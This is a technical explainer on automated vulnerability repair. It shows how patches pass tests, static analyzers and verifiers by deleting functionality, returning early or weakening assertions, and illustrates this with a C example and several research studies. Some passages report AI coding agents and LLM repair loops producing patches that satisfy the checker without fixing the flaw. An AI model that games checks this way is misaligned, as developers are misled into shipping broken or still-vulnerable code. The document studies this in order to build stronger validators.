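# Security patches that pass verification by deleting functionality or weakening checks

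## Patches, checkers and what passing a check means

Automated program repair uses software to fix defects in other software. One branch, automated vulnerability repair, targets defects that an attacker can exploit, such as a write past the end of a buffer. A repair tool proposes a patch, which is an edit to the source code, and a checker accepts or rejects it. The checker may be a set of tests, a static analyzer that scans the source for known kinds of flaws, or a formal verifier that tries to prove a property of the program. A patch can pass any of these checks without repairing the defect. It may delete the feature that contained the flaw, return before the dangerous line runs, or weaken the condition being checked. A developer who trusts the result then ships a program that has lost functionality or is still open to attack.

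### The repair loop

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys 64 vulnerability repair tools and divides the repair process into three steps. A tool first analyzes the program to identify the type and location of the flaw. It then generates one or more candidate patches by filling in templates, searching a space of small edits, solving logical constraints or prompting a language model. The last step, validation, accepts or rejects each candidate.

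Tools built on language models tend to run the last two steps as a loop. In *PracRepair* (2026), for example, the model receives the buggy function, the failing tests and a guess at the root cause. The tool compiles the model's patch and runs every test, with a limit of ten minutes. If something fails, the model receives the failure, revises the diagnosis and writes another patch, until one passes or the tool reaches its retry limit. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a US government contest for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities on their own. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, all seven finalists built some version of this loop. All seven systems rebuilt the patched program and replayed a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the vulnerability. Six also ran the project's own tests.

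In such a loop, the search usually ends when a candidate patch passes validation, so the checker is the tool's only definition of "fixed". Any behavior that the checker does not measure can change without anyone noticing.

### One function, 256 lengths

A small C function can show the problem. It receives a 256-byte message whose first byte gives the length of a name, copies that many bytes into a 16-byte buffer, and returns the length.

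```c
int read_name(const unsigned char msg[256], unsigned char out[16])
{
    int len = msg[0];
    assert(len <= 16);
    for (int i = 0; i < len; i++)
        out[i] = msg[1 + i];
    return len;
}
```

Suppose the caller fills the buffer with zeros beforehand and the name contains no zero bytes, so any missing byte shows up as a zero.

The `assert` line is an assertion, a condition that should hold whenever execution reaches it. Diffblue's *Assertion Checking*, a page in the manual for the C verifier CBMC, describes assertions as statements that "attempt to capture the programmer's intent". In a test build, a false assertion stops the program with an error message. Release builds commonly remove assertions, and without this one, a length of 17 or more makes the loop write past the end of `out`, overwriting adjacent memory.

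*Modular and Verified Automatic Program Repair* (Logozzo and Ball, 2012) defines a good run as an execution of the original program that meets its specification and a bad run as one that violates it, so every run is one or the other. In this function, the first byte of the input gives the length and can hold 256 values. The 17 lengths from 0 to 16 fit the buffer and produce good runs, while the other 239 overflow it and produce bad runs.

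The requirement that no run ever writes outside the buffer is a safety property, meaning a requirement that something bad never happens. A single run that writes outside the buffer shows that the program violates it.

A precondition is a condition that must hold when a function starts. For `read_name`, `msg` must point to 256 readable bytes and `out` to 16 writable ones. A postcondition must hold when the function returns. One reasonable postcondition for `read_name` is that if it returns n ≥ 0, then n is at most 16 and the first n bytes of `out` match the name in the message.

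An assumption looks similar to an assertion, but the checker doesn't prove it. Instead, the checker ignores every run on which the assumption is false. *Proof assumptions*, a guide for people who write software proofs, gives the example of a proof that assumes a buffer is smaller than 100 bytes, so the result covers only such buffers. If someone put the assumption `len <= 16` above the assertion in `read_name`, the checker would discard all 239 bad inputs and pass the function as it stands. If two assumptions contradict each other, no runs are left, and the checker passes even the assertion that 0 equals 1, as an example in Diffblue's *Modeling with Assumptions* shows.

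### What each checker examines

A static analyzer reads source code without running it and reports places that match a pattern typical of some flaw. For `read_name`, the pattern might be a number that comes from outside the program and controls how many bytes the program copies, without first being compared to anything. To validate a patch, the repair tool runs the analyzer again and looks for the alert, a practice that Hu and colleagues call reinspection. In a system GitHub has deployed, an AI agent writes a fix for an alert from the analyzer CodeQL and then re-runs CodeQL to validate the fix, according to GitHub's *autofix for code scanning*. A missing alert means only that the code no longer matches the pattern. Adding a comparison removes the match, and so does deleting the code that copies the bytes. A crude rule that counts any comparison as a guard would also pass a patch that compares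 against the wrong number.

A bounded model checker checks every run of a program up to some length. As Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) explain in *ESBMC*, it unrolls the program's loops to a fixed depth k, negates the safety property and sends the resulting formula to a solver. Any values the solver finds that satisfy the formula describe a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the property. For `read_name`, the solver might return a first byte of 17. The loop in that function never iterates more than 255 times, so unrolling it that far covers every run, and a pass then proves the property. Dantas and colleagues also describe a repair loop around their own checker, ESBMC, in which a language model uses the counterexample to propose a patch and ESBMC verifies the result.

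What a pass proves depends on which properties the user has asked the tool to check. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, demonstrate this by running CBMC on a nine-line function that computes absolute values. With no extra checks requested, CBMC prints "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" but has checked nothing, because the function contains no assertions. With the arithmetic overflow check turned on, the same code fails on the input −2147483648, whose positive counterpart does not fit in 32 bits.

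A deductive verifier tries to prove that a function meets its contract (its precondition and postcondition) for every input and for runs of any length. It assumes the precondition, works through the code statement by statement, and generates logical formulas for a theorem prover to prove. For a loop, the programmer usually must supply an invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass. *Execution-free program repair* (2024) presents Proof2Fix, a repair tool that uses a prover instead of tests to find and fix bugs.

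Such tools can both check an assertion and rely on it. Frama-C, a verification platform for C, first tries to prove an assertion and then assumes it holds for the code below, even if the proof failed, as Frama-C's *assume and assert* (2012) explains. If the bound on `len` were written as an assertion, Frama-C would report the failed assertion but not the overflow in the loop below it, so the whole safety argument would depend on how that one line was worded.

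### Six patches for the same flaw

The table compares six patches to `read_name`. Patches A, D and F take effect before the assertion. The memory-safety check tests whether any of the 256 possible lengths causes a write outside the buffer. The assertion check covers only whatever assertion the patched function still contains. The last column counts the good inputs on which the patched function returns the same value and leaves the same bytes in the buffer as the original.

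| Patch | Edit | Memory-safety check | Check of the written assertion alone | Good inputs that keep their behavior (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Return −1 if the length is above 16 | Pass | Pass | 17 |
| B | Delete the assertion and the copy | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| C | Return −1 on the first line | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| D | Return −1 if the length is above 8 | Pass | Pass | 9 |
| E | Change the assertion to "at most 255" | Fail | Pass | 17 |
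| F | Reduce any length above 16 to 16 | Pass | Pass | 17 |

All six patches pass the assertion check, but for different reasons. A, D and F make the assertion true. B removes it, which leaves the checker with nothing to prove, just as CBMC had nothing to prove about the absolute-value function. C keeps the assertion in the file, but no run reaches it. E replaces it with a condition that no byte can violate. The memory-safety check does not depend on the wording of the assertion, so it catches E, whose loop still overflows on 239 inputs. B, C and D pass this check because they copy too little to cause an overflow.

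B keeps its behavior on only one of the seventeen good inputs, length 0, where there is nothing to copy. On the other sixteen, it returns the right length but leaves the buffer empty. This is arguably worse than C, because a caller can detect C's −1.

D looks the most like a real fix because it differs from A only in having the wrong number. Kroening and colleagues give a similar example in their tutorial, a program that reads a user's name into a 16-byte buffer. They point out that adding a branch that limits the input to 15 characters fixes the bug and makes every proof succeed. A limit of five characters would also make every proof succeed, but it would reject the name Daniel, which belongs to the user in their example.

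A contract helps only partly. B violates the postcondition suggested above because it can return 5 without having copied five bytes, and E violates it too. But the postcondition restricts only results of zero or more. C passes because it never returns such a result, and D passes because it returns −1 for lengths 9 to 16.

### Plausible patches and correct ones

A plausible patch passes every check used to validate it, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch removes the defect and keeps the intended behavior. All six patches are plausible if the assertion check is the only one used, and five are still plausible if the memory-safety check is added.

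A and F both preserve all 17 good inputs and differ only on the 239 bad ones, where A returns an error and F returns the first 16 bytes of the longer name as if they were the whole name. Which is correct depends on what the program's designers want done with overlong names, which neither the assertion nor the buffer size specifies.

The meaning of "plausible" varies slightly between papers because their checks differ. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues call a patch plausible if it produces correct output for every input in a test suite. They also built Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality. Hu and colleagues use the word for patches that have passed validation from a security perspective. Judging correctness usually takes a person. For *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language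 Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), two authors inspected every patch that passed the tests and counted only those equivalent to the reference fix as correct.

Patches like C and D also occur in real code. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) discusses an out-of-bounds write in OpenSC, a software library for smart cards. A function turns a name into a number and uses it as an array index without checking that it lies inside the array. The developers added the missing bound. An incorrect candidate patch added a bound that was off by one and also inverted the test for whether the name had parsed successfully. As a result, the function returns early for every valid name and never creates the file that the caller wanted. With this patch, the program builds, passes the project's tests and no longer crashes on the PoC, so the patch is plausible in the ordinary sense. Sarker and Lahiri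 call a patch plausible only if it also matches the original program's behavior on the non-crashing inputs examined, which this one does not.

*SoK*, an analysis of the AI Cyber Challenge, describes a test in which two reference agents patched the contest's vulnerabilities and experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts found that 20 of 53 such patches from an August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were semantically wrong, as were 26 of 57 from a simpler agent. Some of the wrong patches suppressed a crash without fixing its cause, while others changed behavior that no test covered.

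Better tests would expose many of these patches, but the necessary test often does not exist yet. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two patches, from a Northwestern University study, for a bug in the programming language PHP. One repairs the logic as the maintainers did. The other rejects unusual-looking inputs with an error, so PHP no longer crashes but refuses some calls that it should handle. Both pass PHP's existing tests. Only the test that the maintainers wrote to accompany their own fix separates them, and a repair tool working on a new vulnerability has no such test.

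For `read_name`, anyone can list the 17 good inputs and compare results. That comparison catches B, C and D, but it would pass both E and the unpatched function, so it cannot replace the memory-safety check. Larger programs have no such list, and often no written specification from which to derive one. What must a validator require of a patch so that B, C, D and E all fail?

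## Deleting functionality

Patch B to `read_name` deletes the loop that copies the name, and patch C returns before the loop runs. Both are functionality deletions, which are edits that remove or skip code the program needs. Whether an edit counts depends on its effect on execution, so a patch can add code to a source file and still be a deletion.

### The forms of deletion

Kali, the delete-only repair tool that Qi and colleagues built, can make three kinds of edit. It can remove a statement and everything nested inside it. It can force the condition of an `if` to true or false, so the program always takes the same branch. It can also insert a `return` before a statement, which skips the rest of the function. The inserted `return` gives NULL if the function returns a pointer, and Kali tries both 0 and −1 if it returns an integer. When Qi and colleagues classified the patches of other tools,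 they also counted an inserted `exit`, which ends the whole program, as deleting functionality.

A forced condition is easy to overlook in review. Kali produced this patch for `substr_compare`, a PHP library function that compares part of one string with another:

```diff
-if (len > s1_len - offset) {
+if (len > s1_len - offset && !1) {
     len = s1_len - offset;
 }
```

In C, `!1` means false, so the new condition is always false and the assignment never runs. The patch adds code, but the program behaves as if the whole `if` were gone. That was the right repair here, because the check was obsolete and PHP's developers deleted it too. Qi and colleagues count a patch as a deletion if it behaves like one, whether or not the program needed the code, so their counts include a few correct patches like this.

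Other tools produced deletions that were harder to recognize. GenProg, the best-known tool in the study, often combined several edits in one patch and made them in preprocessed code, where C's macros are already expanded. Qi and colleagues read each patch in context and asked whether a single deletion would have had the same effect.

### Three repair tools re-examined

GenProg builds candidate patches by deleting statements and by copying statements from elsewhere in the same program, then uses a genetic algorithm to favor the candidates that pass more tests. RSRepair replaces the genetic algorithm with random search, and AE works through all single edits while trying to skip equivalent ones. Their developers evaluated them on bugs from a set of 105 defects in large C programs, including PHP, Python and the image library libtiff. Qi and colleagues counted 36 of the 105 as deliberate changes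 in functionality, not bugs. GenProg reportedly repaired 55 of the defects.

Qi and colleagues applied the published patches, recompiled the programs and compared their output with the correct output. Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches gave correct output on the tests that had supposedly validated them. The same was true of 27 of AE's 54 patches and 44 of the 120 RSRepair patches they examined, which were the first five for each defect.

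They traced the discrepancy to what they call weak proxies, acceptance tests that check something easier than whether the output is correct. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, 73 checked only the exit code, a number a program returns when it ends, which by convention is zero if it succeeded. A libtiff tool could write a ruined image, or no image, and still pass. As a result, GenProg accepted 137 libtiff patches that failed a comparison of the actual output.

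The script that ran the PHP tests was itself written in PHP, and the test harness ran it with the patched version of PHP. The harness then checked only the upper eight bits of the result, which are zero when a program crashes, so a patch that broke PHP badly enough to crash the script counted as a success. Only 29 of GenProg's 196 PHP patches really passed.

The table shows what remained once Qi and colleagues had corrected the checks, with Kali for comparison.

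| Tool | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | not applicable | 27 | 3 | all |

GenProg's five correct patches, which fixed two defects, were also deletions. Of its other 105 plausible patches, 99 were deletions that did not repair the defect.

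Deleting code can satisfy a test that demands correct output. Qi and colleagues found that often one test exercised a defect in a feature and no other test used that feature. Removing the feature gave the expected output on that test and changed nothing that the other tests measured. Some of the resulting patches left the compression program gzip unable to decompress non-zero files, and PHP unable to initialize elements of an associative array to integers. For the PHP defect, the developers inserted one line, while GenProg and AE deleted two, according to the patches printed in Long's *Automatic Patch Generation via Learning from Successful Human Patches* (2018).

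In an extreme case, an older GenProg patch for the text-search program `look` replaced a line of the search with `exit(0)`, so the program stopped without printing anything. The patch passed because the correct output for every test in the suite was empty.

Qi and colleagues checked whether better tests would lead GenProg to better patches. They repaired the test scripts, added a test that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on every combination of defect and random seed that had produced one. The reruns produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches.

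One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely have generated the correct patch. A newer tool, SPR, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could generate only three of those. The genetic algorithm also had little to guide it. For most defects, the unpatched program failed only one test, so a partial repair scored no better than the original.

Qi and colleagues correctly conclude that stronger tests do not help GenProg produce correct patches. Such tests would still help anyone deciding whether to merge its output, since having no patch is better than having a wrong one that looks validated.

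### Kali as a control

Kali was built to test the suspicion that nearly all the plausible patches were deletions. If they were, a tool that could only delete functionality should perform about as well as the other tools.

Kali first ranks the program's statements by how many failing tests run them, with the highest counts first. It breaks ties in favor of statements that run in fewer passing tests, and then those that run later in the failing tests. For the top 500 statements, it tries all the forced conditions, then all the inserted returns, then all the removals. It runs each candidate patch on the failing tests and then the passing ones, and drops the candidate at the first wrong output. This search produced fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect, compared with what appear to be tens of thousands for the older tools, and Kali typically found its patches in tens of minutes.

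As the table shows, Kali matched AE and did better than GenProg and RSRepair, although it cannot write new program logic. Because a delete-only tool can produce at least as many plausible patches as the other tools, their counts are no evidence that they can repair bugs.

Qi and colleagues think Kali's patches can help a developer find bugs, since a deletion that changes the failing output shows which code is involved. They do not recommend Kali for fixing bugs. Kali produced plausible but incorrect patches for 24 defects, and for 13 of these, a patch changed a line that the developers' own fix also modified.

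### Removed checks and new overflows

Some deletions did more damage than the original defect. In one libtiff bug, the faulty code was a check against integer overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 65,536 times 65,536 comes out as 0. A program that uses such a result as a buffer size will reserve too little memory and then write past the end of the buffer.

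The libtiff check was coded incorrectly. It fired in one test when it should not have, and no test required it to fire. The generated patches removed the check, which in effect reintroduced CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability from an earlier version of libtiff that let a remote attacker run arbitrary code. Long shows that the developers modified two lines in their repair, while GenProg and AE deleted three.

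The compiler fbc had a similar bug. A check that prevented a buffer overflow was too conservative and rejected input that would have fit. The generated patches also removed this check, which made the overflow possible.

The same thing could happen to `read_name`. Suppose a team ships patch D, which wrongly rejects names longer than 8 bytes, and a user complains that a 12-byte name fails. The team adds a test with that name and runs Kali, which forces the condition `len > 8` to false. The 12-byte name and all shorter ones now work, so the tests pass. In a release build without the assertion, all 239 bad lengths overflow the buffer again.

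Deleting code other than checks can also replace a memory error with another problem. For one defect in PHP and one in the network analyzer Wireshark, the tools removed the statements that release memory. This eliminated the memory management errors, but it typically introduces a leak that may eventually make the program run out of memory. Qi and colleagues note that human developers often work around difficult memory management defects in the same way.

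Qi and colleagues also went back to the 11 patches in the first two GenProg papers, nine of which simply deleted functionality. Three are worth describing:

- The game atris builds the name of its settings file with a call that overflows a buffer if the path to the user's home directory is longer than 2,048 characters. The patch removes the call. The overflow is gone, but the program goes on to open a file whose name it never set.
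- The web server nullhttpd loses the comparison that recognizes POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. Every such request now gets an error page.
- The conversion program units keeps its overflow. Instead of fixing it, the patch clears the table of units whenever a user types one that the program does not recognize, so every later conversion fails.

### Why deletions pass in Java projects

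Qi and colleagues studied defects from a handful of C programs. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) looked at a much wider sample and asked why each deletion had passed.

The researchers started with 14,132 failed builds of open-source Java projects from between February 2017 and September 2018. A build automatically compiles a project and runs its tests after a change. They kept the builds in which exactly one test had failed or crashed and reran them to see whether the failure still occurred. That left 1,918 builds from 674 projects. They ran jKali, a Java version of Kali, on each one to search for every deletion that made the tests pass.

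jKali found at least one such patch for 52 builds, or 2.7 percent. The researchers called a patch correct if it was identical or equivalent in behavior to the developers' fix. They sorted the builds by the reason the patch had passed:

| Reason | Builds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The patch is correct | 2 | The patch removes an assignment that the developers also removed |
| Weak test suite | 24 | The patch stops a program from setting its HTTP headers, and the test looks only at the status code |
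| Buggy test | 9 | A developer made the program trim its output but left the old expectation in the test, and the patch undoes the trimming |
| Rottening test | 6 | The test examines a "priority" field only if the field exists, and the patch stops the program from adding it |
| Flaky test | 11 | The test fails only when an operation happens to time out, and the patch changes code that the test never runs |

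A rottening test contains an assertion that runs only under some condition. If a patch makes the condition false, the test passes without checking anything. A flaky test passes or fails at random, so a patch can pass it by chance. The researchers confirmed that a test suite was weak by adding an assertion or a test that rejected the patch.

For a developer, a deletion that passes is mostly a sign that something is wrong with the tests, as it was in 50 of the 52 builds. In 19 of the 33 builds where the researchers could identify the human fix, developers had changed the tests or their data, not the program. Sometimes contradictory patches also reveal the problem. For one build, jKali found a patch that forced a condition to true and another that forced the same condition to false, and both passed. The test result apparently did not depend on that condition, and Ginelli and colleagues concluded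 that the test was probably flaky. Running the failing test several times before accepting any patch would catch many of these cases.

The patches were less useful for finding the faulty line. In 14 builds the developers had changed the program itself, and in eight of those the deletion was somewhere else. Ginelli and colleagues attribute these misses to how jKali ranks suspicious lines. The result was more encouraging for the C programs, where just over half of Kali's wrong patches touched a line that the developers changed.

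Deletion probably satisfies the tests much less often than early work suggested. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of 105 defects, or 26 percent, and other early studies reported rates between 9 and 36 percent. Ginelli and colleagues, who found a rate of 2.7 percent, suspect that the early benchmarks were too small and too selectively chosen. Another large collection of Java builds gave a rate of about 3 percent. These lower rates do not contradict the 2015 finding that 104 of 110 plausible GenProg patches were deletions. That finding covers only the cases where the tool reported success, and deletions can make up most of a weak tool's accepted patches even if they are rare among all failures.

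### Overfitting and over-strict guards

Researchers often classify deletion as overfitting, a term borrowed from machine learning. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) defines a patch as overfitting if it passes the tests used to build it but fails some of the tests held back. The study used 998 buggy versions of small programs, written by students in a first programming course, each with two independent sets of tests. A repair tool used one set to build a patch, and the researchers checked the patch against the other. Patches built with less thorough tests overfitted more, and the students' own fixes also overfitted.

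This definition concerns the result of a patch, whatever the edit looks like. Many deletions overfit, but the `substr_compare` patch deletes code and is correct. A patch can also overfit without deleting anything that a good run needs. Suppose a patch to `read_name` returns −1 only if the length is exactly 17, because the PoC used that length. All 17 good inputs behave as before, but the other 238 bad lengths still overflow the buffer.

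If a verifier that covers every input replaces the tests, it finds the failure at length 18 and rejects the overfitted patch, but it still accepts patch C. Checking more inputs for the same safety property catches patches that overfit to a PoC, but not patches that delete functionality.

Patch D's guard belongs in the function, and only its limit is wrong. For lengths 9 to 16, D skips needed code and has the same effect as C, so one could call it a partial deletion. But the two problems are found and fixed differently. Almost any test with a valid name exposes C, while only a name with a length in that range exposes D. The fix for D is to correct the limit, and the fbc case shows what can happen when a tool removes such a guard instead.

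This also limits what banning certain edits can achieve. *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016) proposed a list of transformations that a repair tool must not use, and reported that the resulting patches deleted less functionality. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* (2020) added such rules to a Java version of GenProg, and the number of plausible patches across 14 bugs fell from 67 to 29.

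Banning certain forms of patch takes little compute and removes many bad candidates before any test runs. But a rule against deleting `if` statements would also reject the correct `substr_compare` repair. Patches A and D differ only in a number, so no rule about forms can distinguish them.

### From test suites to verifiers

GenProg, RSRepair, AE and Kali all relied on tests. Kali could only delete code, while the other three could also copy it from elsewhere in the program. A language model can write new code, so the 2015 proportions can't be used to estimate how often one deletes functionality.

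A verifier would also catch some of these failures. The fbc patch would fail a memory-safety proof that covers every input, because some input overflows the buffer without the guard. The libtiff patch would fail too, if the proof covers the code that uses the miscalculated size. Proofs have no close counterpart to flaky tests.

Other failures carry over almost unchanged. A missing static-analysis alert is weak evidence that a program has been repaired, just as an exit code of zero is weak evidence that an image is correct. The Java test that skips its assertion when a field is absent resembles patch C, whose assertion never runs.

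Anyone who builds a validator, whether from tests or proofs, can also use a delete-only tool like Kali as a control to see which deletions the validator accepts. If a verifier still accepts a function after its body has been reduced to `return -1`, the function's contract does not require it to do any work. The postcondition suggested for `read_name` has this gap.

In one respect, a safety verifier offers less protection than the test suites that GenProg's incorrect patches passed. Those suites included tests that the original program already passed, and each of these tests required some particular behavior, even if only an exit code, whereas a safety property requires none. A test that sends `read_name` a five-byte name and checks the result rejects patches B and C, even though both can be proved never to write outside the buffer.

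## Why a verifier accepts code that does less

Patch C passes verification correctly, because a function that copies nothing cannot write outside the buffer. A faster solver or a longer time limit would not change this result, which follows from the definition of a safety property.

### The argument step by step

1. A program violates a safety property only if at least one of its runs does.
2. Taking runs away from a program cannot create a violation, because every run that remains was there before.
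3. If no run reaches the dangerous operation, no run can perform it wrongly.

A program that never reaches the dangerous operation therefore passes the check.

The formula inside a bounded model checker has the same structure. Tihanyi, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *A New Era in Software Security*, write it out in their description of ESBMC-AI, the repair loop built around the checker ESBMC:

```
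BMC(k) = I(s1) ∧ T(s1,s2) ∧ … ∧ T(sk−1,sk) ∧ ( ¬φ(s1) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sk) )
```

Here s1 to sk are successive states of the program, each consisting of the values of all variables and the current position in the code. I is true if s1 is a possible starting state, T is true if the program can get from one state to the next in one step, and φ is true if a state is safe. The solver can make the whole formula true only if the program can reach an unsafe state within the bound.

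If a patch only removes steps, the original program could take every step the patched program can, so any states that satisfy the new formula also satisfy the old one. The patch therefore cannot have introduced a violation, and it may have removed the only route to one. The formula does not describe what the program is supposed to achieve.

Patch C doesn't fit the second premise exactly. It has as many runs as the original, but they stop before they do anything. The argument still works within the function, because cutting a run short cannot add a bad write to it. But the returned −1 is new, and it can make the caller overflow one of its own buffers. If the caller passes the result to `memcpy` as a length without checking it, the C language converts −1 to the largest size the type can hold. A verifier that examines only `read_name` would miss this overflow. Patch A creates the same risk,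 but only for overlong names.

### Deleted statements and new bad runs

The second premise is about runs, whereas a patch edits statements. Deleting a statement can make new runs possible, as the fbc and libtiff patches did when they removed a guard. Deleting an initialization can do it too:

```diff
-int len = msg[0];
+int len;
```

After this edit, `len` holds whatever was in memory. A sound verifier never passes a program that violates the property, so it has to allow for every possible value of `len`, including 5,000. A message with a first byte of 5 was a good input before the edit but can now overflow the buffer.

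Adding patch A's guard to the function removes the overflow, because the guard stops every value above 16. The function still reads uninitialized memory and returns a meaningless length, but a verifier reports this only if it checks for such reads. In Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, this check is an unstable option that users must turn on.

Rechecking the whole program does catch many new violations. In an example from Tihanyi and colleagues, a program computes (A + B) × 1000, and once a language model fixes an overflow in the addition, the multiplication may overflow instead. ESBMC-AI repaired 70 percent of the addition overflows in one round and 88 percent after a second. The models also often tried to fix an array access beyond the upper bound by adding 1 to the bound. ESBMC rejected one such patch because the violation had only moved from 80 to 81.

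The checker's settings can weaken this protection. ESBMC-AI ran ESBMC with every loop unrolled once and turned off the check that one pass is enough, so the checker ignored runs that needed more passes. With those settings, it would miss the overflow in the copying loop of `read_name` even if the code were unchanged, because the first write outside the buffer comes on the seventeenth pass.

### Vacuous success

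A verifier's success is vacuous if the property holds only because no run reaches the relevant code, or because the verifier assumed what it was supposed to prove. *Proof dependencies* (2023), a guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in deductive verifier, gives contradictory assumptions and unreachable code as the two causes. A patch can introduce contradictory assumptions by editing the specification, but patch C needs only an early `return` to make the relevant code unreachable.

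Kani labels a check like C's assertion "UNREACHABLE", and its *Verification results* page explains that the property then "holds vacuously". In that page's sample summary, none of the 786 checks failed and 41 were unreachable, but the overall verdict is still "SUCCESSFUL". A repair loop that reads only the verdict would miss the warning.

Patch B is harder to detect than C because it deletes the assertion along with the copy. A tool that looks for unreachable checks would flag C but miss B. Comparing the lists of checks before and after the patch would show that B removed some, although a legitimate patch can also remove checks. Neither method catches D. Its proof isn't vacuous, because lengths from 0 to 8 still reach both the assertion and the loop.

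Hardware engineers encountered vacuous success long before language models wrote patches. For example, the rule "every request gets a reply" holds for a chip that never receives a request. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with identifying this problem in 2001 and giving an efficient way to detect it. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes their experience at IBM, where typically 20 percent of formulas were trivially valid in the first verification runs. These trivially valid formulas always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment.

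*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes a similar test, called smoke testing, that several software verifiers offer. The tool inserts the assertion `false` at various points in the program. If the verifier can prove `false` at one of them, either no run reaches that point or the assumptions contradict each other. In patch C, the verifier could prove `false` anywhere after the `return`. Such a result should prompt a review but not an automatic rejection, because the correct `substr_compare` patch also makes a line unreachable.

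Tomb and Joshi's own method also finds reachable code that the specification leaves unconstrained. It labels each statement and records which labels the solver used in the proof. A statement counts as covered if some change to it could make verification fail. In their example, the verifier checks only that a binary search's array accesses stay in bounds. The calculation of the middle position is covered, but a programmer could change the `return` statements arbitrarily and the proof would still succeed.

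The same applies to patch A if the verifier checks only memory safety. The proof depends on the guard and the loop limits, but not on which bytes the loop copies or which number the function returns, though a caller needs both results.

### Requirements that an empty function fails

A postcondition can require those results. For `read_name`, it could require that for any length up to 16, the function returns that length and copies that many bytes of the name. B, C and D all violate this. The weaker postcondition from the first section let C and D through because it ignores negative results. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in an early version of the paper's own code generator. The only postcondition required the result to be at least 0, so a program that always returned 0 satisfied it.

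Even a strong postcondition applies only if the function returns. If the first line of `read_name` were an endless loop, the function would never write outside the buffer and never return a wrong result. To reject this code, a verifier must also prove that the function terminates. This is a progress requirement, which means that something good must eventually happen. Dafny checks termination, so it would reject the endless loop, but it would accept `return -1` in a function without a postcondition.

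*SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs. Every specification comes with a control that detects preconditions no input can satisfy and functions that can never return, because either would otherwise make the specification accept every candidate.

Security checks seldom include requirements like these. According to the research paper *Kani*, a bounded model checker tests by default for safety properties such as the absence of arithmetic overflow, division by zero and failed assertions. These properties are attractive because they apply to any program and take little manual work. A postcondition has to be written by someone who can describe what the particular function is for. ESBMC-AI checked for overflows and memory leaks, but its programs came with no postconditions describing their purpose.

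Even when a verifier is designed around postconditions, programs may be written without them. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method that generates programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the 1,640 programs written for HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The example in the prompt had none either, and it listed the expected outputs in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Many of these programs may be correct, but the 99.1 percent acceptance rate isn't evidence that they are.

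Requiring a postcondition helps only if the postcondition describes the right behavior. In Vempaty and colleagues' generator, every verified component had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. Still, 11.5 percent of the verified programs on one set of Rust tasks and 14.8 percent on another failed hidden tests.

### Static analyzers and deleted calls

Many static-analysis queries look for a path from attacker-controlled input to a dangerous call, such as one that runs a shell command. If a patch deletes the call, the path has no endpoint and the analyzer reports nothing. As with the verifier, this result is correct, because an attacker cannot exploit a call that no longer exists. However, deleting the code that cleans the input can create a path and trigger an alert, just as deleting a guard can create a bad run.

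An analyzer may also overlook a path that still exists, but researchers often use missing alerts to measure whether language models write secure code. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discard programs that don't compile, then count each remaining program as secure if it triggers no CodeQL query, so a function that compiles and does nothing would count as secure.

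Sun and colleagues changed a small part of each model's parameters to make its code more secure. With one editing method, the share of secure programs from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 67.7 to 79.2 percent, but its success rate on HumanEval at the lowest randomness setting fell from 38.1 to 24.0 percent. The security and functionality scores came from different tasks, so they don't show whether the programs that became secure also stopped working.

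### Scoring security and functionality together

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, measured both on the same code. Their subject was writing new programs, not repairing old ones. They tested four techniques for making a model's code more secure:

- SVEN and SafeCoder train the model further on secure and insecure code.
- CodeGuard+ adds security instructions to the prompt and steers the model toward secure code as it writes.
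- PromSec scans the code, revises it and uses the result to write a new prompt, and repeats this until the scanner finds nothing.

The researchers applied these techniques to small open models and also tried PromSec on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The models wrote Python programs for more than 2,300 tasks, each with several tests. For the combined score, a program counted as secure only if three static analyzers (CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit) found no problems.

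CodeQL alone would have been nearly useless for comparing the techniques because it rated almost all the programs secure, even those from unmodified models. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, it found only two of the 21 vulnerable programs.

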